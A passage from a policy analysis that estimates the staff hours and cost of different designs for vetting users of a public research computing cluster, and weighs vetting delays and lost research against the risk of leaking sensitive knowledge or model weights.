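Suppose a cluster has 10,000 users in 2,000 projects, with five people in each. Its managers want thorough vetting but have to decide whom to vet. The estimates below use these assumptions:

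- Vetting one person takes four staff hours. Staff confirm the person's identity and job, read their CV and publications, resolve any matches on restricted-party lists, and record a decision.
- Sorting a project by subject takes 15 minutes.
- A specialist's review of a large or sensitive project takes ten hours.
- There are 50 large projects and 100 sensitive ones, with no overlap.
- A full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year.
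- As with ATAS, 2% of the people who go through vetting wait more than six weeks.

The table has one row for users at foreign institutions and another for all users who aren't US citizens. The first uses EMSL's figure of 7%. The second assumes 40%, a little below the share of new doctorates who held temporary visas, because a cluster's users also include professors and undergraduates.

| Who goes through vetting | People | Staff hours | Full-time staff for a year | People who wait over six weeks |
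|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 40,000 | 25 | 200 |
| Everyone who isn't a US citizen | 4,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 80 |
| People at foreign institutions | 700 | 2,800 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Members of large or sensitive projects | 750 | 5,000 | 3.1 | 15 |

The last total consists of 3,000 hours for vetting the 750 people, 1,500 for the specialists' reviews and 500 for sorting all 2,000 projects.

Most university centres cannot vet every user. The Department of Energy could afford to vet more people, but more than 38,000 researchers rely on its science facilities, according to ESC (2025), a coalition that campaigns for the department's science budget. Spending four hours vetting each of them would take 152,000 hours, or a year's work for 95 people.

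Vetting people at foreign institutions is the cheapest design, and ACCESS's 2026 rules come closest to it. The project-based design costs nearly twice as much, but it also covers Americans and includes paying a specialist to look at the work itself. It would vet only about 300 non-citizens, compared with 4,000 under a citizenship rule.

Those savings depend on a narrow definition of "sensitive". If a vaguely worded question brought in 400 projects instead of 100, the project-based design would take 14,000 hours, almost as many as vetting every non-citizen.

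The delays would also affect small projects more than large ones. A team that wants a very large allocation already waits months for a review panel, so staff could vet the team's members during that time without adding to the wait. A student with a small project on viruses could otherwise start the next day, but would have to wait as long as the vetting took.

A lighter check would take much less staff time. If software compared each name with the lists and staff spent an average of five minutes per person, checking all 10,000 users would take 833 staff hours, about half of one person's working year. This check would mostly catch people who disclosed that they worked for a listed employer.

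Continuing supervision takes far more staff time than vetting. If staff spent an hour a month following each user's work, the cluster would need 120,000 staff hours a year, three times as many as it needs to vet everyone initially.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that AI companies can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad if they vet people by risk. On these figures, a public cluster could take the same approach with about three extra staff, as long as it judged risk mainly by the project.

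### Whether the burden is worth accepting

Supporters of vetting can fairly reply that nobody has a right to free computing time. Taxpayers fund it, and PIs already accept conditions such as progress reports. A few more questions, or even a few weeks' wait, may be reasonable in exchange for time that would cost thousands of dollars elsewhere.

This argument works well for conditions that apply to everyone or that relate to the danger. It is weaker for conditions based on origin, because a public body that gives something away still has to be fair about who gets it. Access is also hardly optional for a student whose adviser's whole project runs on the cluster.

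The other argument for strict checks is that some losses are permanent. Malhotra told Parliament that once someone has shared sensitive knowledge, nobody can recover it, and the same is true of a model's weights. One serious leak could therefore outweigh many delays.

At $75 an hour, vetting all 10,000 users would cost roughly $3 million, and the project-based design would cost roughly $375,000. If a serious leak would do $1 billion of damage, vetting everyone would pay for itself by reducing the chance of a leak by 0.3 percentage points, and the project-based design by reducing it by about 0.04 points. These reductions are small, and a high enough estimate of the damage can justify almost any check. But the vetting has to stop a leak that would otherwise have happened, and nobody has measured how often it does.

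The calculation also leaves out the research lost when vetting drives people away. Vetting the 4,000 non-citizens would cost $1.2 million in staff time. If it drove away 1% of them, and each person's research was worth $100,000 a year, the country would lose $4 million of research in the first year.
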